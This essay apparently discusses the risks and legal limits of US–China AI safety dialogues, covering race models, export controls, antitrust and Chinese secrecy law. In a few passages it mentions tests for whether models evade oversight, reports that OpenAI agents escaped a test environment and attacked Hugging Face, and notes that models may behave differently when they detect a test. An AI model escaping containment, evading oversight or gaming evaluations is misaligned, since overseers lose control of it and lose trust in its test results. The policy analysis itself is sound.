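| Tests of whether a model can evade oversight | A rival would struggle to use this ability as a weapon | Methods that also help build better agents |

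Researchers are already discussing at least one of these subjects. In March 2026, staff of the Safe AI Forum met Chinese scholars at Fudan University to compare how their countries regulate frontier AI, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*.

The last row of the table is now the most outdated. Testers often strengthen an ability on purpose to see how far it goes, so teaching someone to test for bioweapons skills partly teaches them how to bring those skills out. Guest and Williams thought tests for evading oversight were safer to share because they could hardly imagine a rival using that ability against another country. That was reasonable in 2024, but two years later OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, and a hacker would want a system that can do that. Organisers should now treat methods for bringing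 out this behaviour almost as cautiously as weapons tests, though methods for detecting it still seem much safer to share.

### Whether it is safer not to know

Two formal models lead to different conclusions about whether learning about a rival's progress makes a race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *x*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is *x* − *s*, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score always wins, and its system works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

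A team receives 1 if it builds a successful system, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

For two teams with *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, the risk of disaster is zero if neither team knows even its own capability, because both take full precautions. If each team knows only its own capability, the formulas give a risk of 33 per cent. If each knows both teams' capabilities, the risk is 42 per cent, because a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead.

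Armstrong and colleagues concluded that the teams would be better off knowing nothing about capabilities, including their own, but that isn't realistic for today's developers, who know a good deal about their own systems. A dialogue can only affect what they know about each other, and the effect of that knowledge on risk depends on enmity and on how much capability matters. If *μ* and *e* are both 0.5, sharing information lowers the risk from 78 per cent, when each team knows only its own capability, to 67 per cent, when each also knows the other's.

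Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their model, state *i* beats state *j* with probability

exp(*m* × *kᵢ*) / [exp(*m* × *kᵢ*) + exp(*m* × *kⱼ*)],

where *k* is a state's score and *m* is decisiveness, or how reliably a lead turns into victory. A state that leads by 0.5 wins about 62 per cent of the time if *m* is 1, and more than 99 per cent of the time if *m* is 10.

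Knowledge of the rival now has two opposite effects. States that discover they are far apart compete less, while those that discover they are close together cut back on safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the first effect is stronger unless decisiveness is high, so public knowledge is usually safer than private knowledge. The 2013 model is the extreme case in which luck plays no part, and this assumption is the main reason the two models disagree.

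Nobody knows how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expected a race to be highly decisive when the new technology is an iteration of an existing one. If the next frontier model is mostly a larger version of the last, disclosure may be more dangerous than their general result suggests.

Ignorance can also make people reckless. The same paper notes that uncertainty about German progress helped lead the Manhattan Project to put speed ahead of safety. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) identifies uncertainty about the balance of power as one factor that could make a race severely destabilising. However, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) suggests that resolving uncertainty about the technology, specifically about what building superintelligence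 requires, might make a confident front-runner more willing to race.

An organiser can't use these models to decide whether to allow a particular disclosure, partly because the models treat each country or team as a single calculating player. Guest and Williams considered national security a firmer reason for caution than disclosure's uncertain effect on the race, which seems right.

### Research that rivals could share

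*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines joint research rather than conversation. It assesses four areas by whether cooperation could advance AI capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other sensitive information, or give someone a chance to do harm, for example by planting a backdoor in shared software.

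| Area | Advances capabilities everywhere | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Allows harmful acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

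Protocols did best because they mostly record what everyone already knows. They include a shared definition of an AI incident, which the new American-Chinese channel will need. Verification also did well because it checks claims one side has already made, such as how much computing power a training run used. But inspectors might notice how a data centre's owner protects it, and a rival might hide a flaw in the checking software to cheat later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the software openly and paying outsiders to find flaws.

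Evaluations are riskier partly because testers need to know how to get the best performance out of a model. For example, telling language models to "think step by step" made them much better at many tasks. A tester who shares a new trick like this may be showing others how to improve their models. Infrastructure is risky because people can use shared computers for other purposes.

The study didn't compare the benefits of the four areas, so the safest one may not be the most useful. Its authors all worked at Western institutions, and officials in Beijing might see data centre inspections as far more than a minimal risk.

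The United States has shared safety technology with an enemy before. In the early 1960s it described to the Soviet Union the basic design of locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. Training an AI system from human feedback also makes it safer, but this technique is harder to separate from the system itself.

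American and Chinese researchers already publish together, and wrote more than 46,000 joint papers on AI in a decade, more than any other pair of countries, according to The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025). On AI safety, Bucknall and colleagues found that China overtook Britain in 2017 as American researchers' most frequent foreign partner and stayed ahead, although most American safety papers had no foreign co-author. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimated that safety made up only about 2 per cent of AI research from 2018 to 2023. About 30 per cent of the safety articles had American authors and 12 per cent had Chinese ones, though the count left out work published only in Chinese.

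These figures show that contact between the two countries' researchers is normal. They offer little evidence about whether it is safe to discuss unpublished work, because every paper counted was written for publication.

### Export controls on knowledge

American export law can apply to a conversation. Under the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations, giving controlled technical knowledge to a foreign national may count as an export, even if both people are in the United States. Whether it requires a licence depends on the information shared and the listener's nationality and employer. Much broader licence requirements apply to organisations on the American trade blacklist, such as Zhipu AI. Bucknall and colleagues note that academics with foreign collaborators are commonly advised to check that list and the Commerce Control List, which catalogues controlled items.

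One catalogue entry particularly relevant to frontier AI covers technology for developing "intrusion software", roughly programs that get past a computer's defences to take data or run someone else's commands. The entry makes exceptions for reporting vulnerabilities and responding to cyber incidents, so an engineer has more freedom to warn a Chinese company about a security flaw in its software than to explain how to build a tool that exploits it.

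The regulations generally don't apply to published information, or to research that scientists are free to publish and intend to publish. A paper on a public website counts as published, and so does a talk at a conference open to the interested public. A talk at a private meeting doesn't, because the organisers choose who may attend. A participant can avoid much of the legal risk by posting a paper before the meeting, with her employer's permission, and discussing only what is in it. If she adds the unpublished trick that makes the method work, the exemption doesn't cover that disclosure. A wilful violation is punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

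So an engineer may be allowed to publish something that she could not share privately with a Chinese colleague. Publishing solves her legal problem but can make proliferation worse, because terrorists can also read the paper.

The rules can also change quickly, so participants should check them before each meeting. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models, and in May the Trump administration said it would rescind them.

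### Talking about a slowdown

Antitrust law is more of a problem when competitors discuss slowing down. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and American courts are especially hostile to competitors who agree to limit output. If OpenAI and ByteDance agreed to delay their next models by six months, a prosecutor or a customer might argue that they had agreed to limit output.

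Good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had banned competitive bidding, arguing that it led to unsafe work. The court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies could argue that their case is different, particularly if they adopted a narrow safety standard and didn't fix release dates, but the ruling explains why Amodei thinks companies may need government help.

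Participants take much less risk when they compare published test methods or discuss how to recognise a dangerous result. Companies may also jointly ask the American government for a law that slows them all down, because the courts generally protect joint petitions. Discussing release dates, computing budgets or prices is dangerous, because an agreement doesn't have to be written down to be illegal. A nod followed by two matching delays could count against the companies in court. China's Anti-Monopoly Law also restricts agreements between competitors to limit the development of new technology, with exemptions for some public interests.

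### Officials and employers

The Logan Act worries newcomers more than it should. Congress passed it in 1799 after George Logan, a Quaker doctor from Philadelphia, went to Paris on his own initiative to ease a conflict with France. It prohibits American citizens from dealing with a foreign government without authority to influence its conduct in a dispute with the United States. The Act's wording could cover some conversations with Chinese officials at a track 1.5 meeting.

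Prosecutors are known to have obtained only two indictments under the Logan Act, in 1803 and 1852, and neither led to a conviction. The first was against a Kentucky farmer who had written a newspaper article. The act did not stop the NRDC from making a seismometer agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences in 1986. An American participant can reduce the remaining risk by telling officials about the meeting and never claiming to speak for them.

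An employer is far more likely to act. Company staff normally sign confidentiality agreements, and a company can dismiss or sue someone who breaks one. An employee who gives away a trade secret knowing that it will benefit a foreign government can also face up to 15 years in prison. Whistleblower laws offer little protection for disclosures made in these dialogues. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities or through the right channels inside the company, but it doesn't cover disclosures to a foreign academic. The Chatham House Rule bars participants from revealing who said something, but it doesn't give anyone permission to share confidential information.

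### What Chinese law adds

The limits are less clear for Chinese participants. China revised its state secrets law in 2024 and added rules on "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could do harm if they leaked. In 2023 it had widened its counter-espionage law to cover other documents and data related to national security and interests. An engineer can't easily predict whether an official will place a test result in one of these categories. Giving state secrets to a foreign organisation can bring a life sentence in the most serious cases.

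China also restricts technology exports, and in 2020 it added some AI technologies to its control list, including certain recommendation algorithms. In 2026 the commerce ministry talked with developers about limiting foreign access to their best models, so a Chinese engineer can't assume he is still allowed to repeat what he explained at the last meeting. His American counterparts shouldn't take his silence as proof that his company has done no testing.

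### A question about cyber tests

Suppose a Chinese professor asks an American engineer how her company tests its models for dangerous hacking skills. The Carnegie Endowment supports limited sharing of information about emerging threats and of good practices for detecting dangerous capabilities. The engineer's answer could be a useful example, but it could also teach someone how to make a model better at hacking.

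A participant from an AI company may describe what her company has already published, provided she adds nothing to it. For example, its reports might explain that testers put a model on a practice network cut off from the internet, ask it to retrieve a hidden file and count how often it succeeds. She may also discuss testing problems covered in the research literature, such as that a model may have seen the task during training or may behave differently when it detects a test.

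She needs clearance for lessons the company hasn't published. For example, the first practice network may have been too easy and given a misleading result, or an agent may have escaped through a fault the company has since fixed. Other developers could learn from either. Before she shares these lessons, the company should check whether the details fall under export controls, reveal what an unreleased model can do, or expose a customer. Even the date a new test began may need clearance, since it could suggest that a model had recently become more dangerous.

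A participant from an AI company must withhold the prompts, tools and extra training that bring out a model's strongest hacking skills. She must also withhold unreleased models' test scores, details of how the company protects its model weights, and any unfixed software weaknesses that a model has found. The company should report those weaknesses to the software's maker.

The professor may then ask whether her newest model passed. She should decline to answer about any unreleased model, even a weak one. If she reassured him about weak models and declined to answer only about strong ones, he could infer from her silence that a model was strong. If he asks whether her company would delay a release in return for a Chinese delay, she can repeat its public position but should not bargain.

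Participants can still have a useful conversation if the organisers invent the test results. The organisers could describe a fictional model that breaks into a practice network in one attempt out of 50, then ask both sides whether they would want more testing before release. The participants would learn where their judgments differ without discussing any real system.
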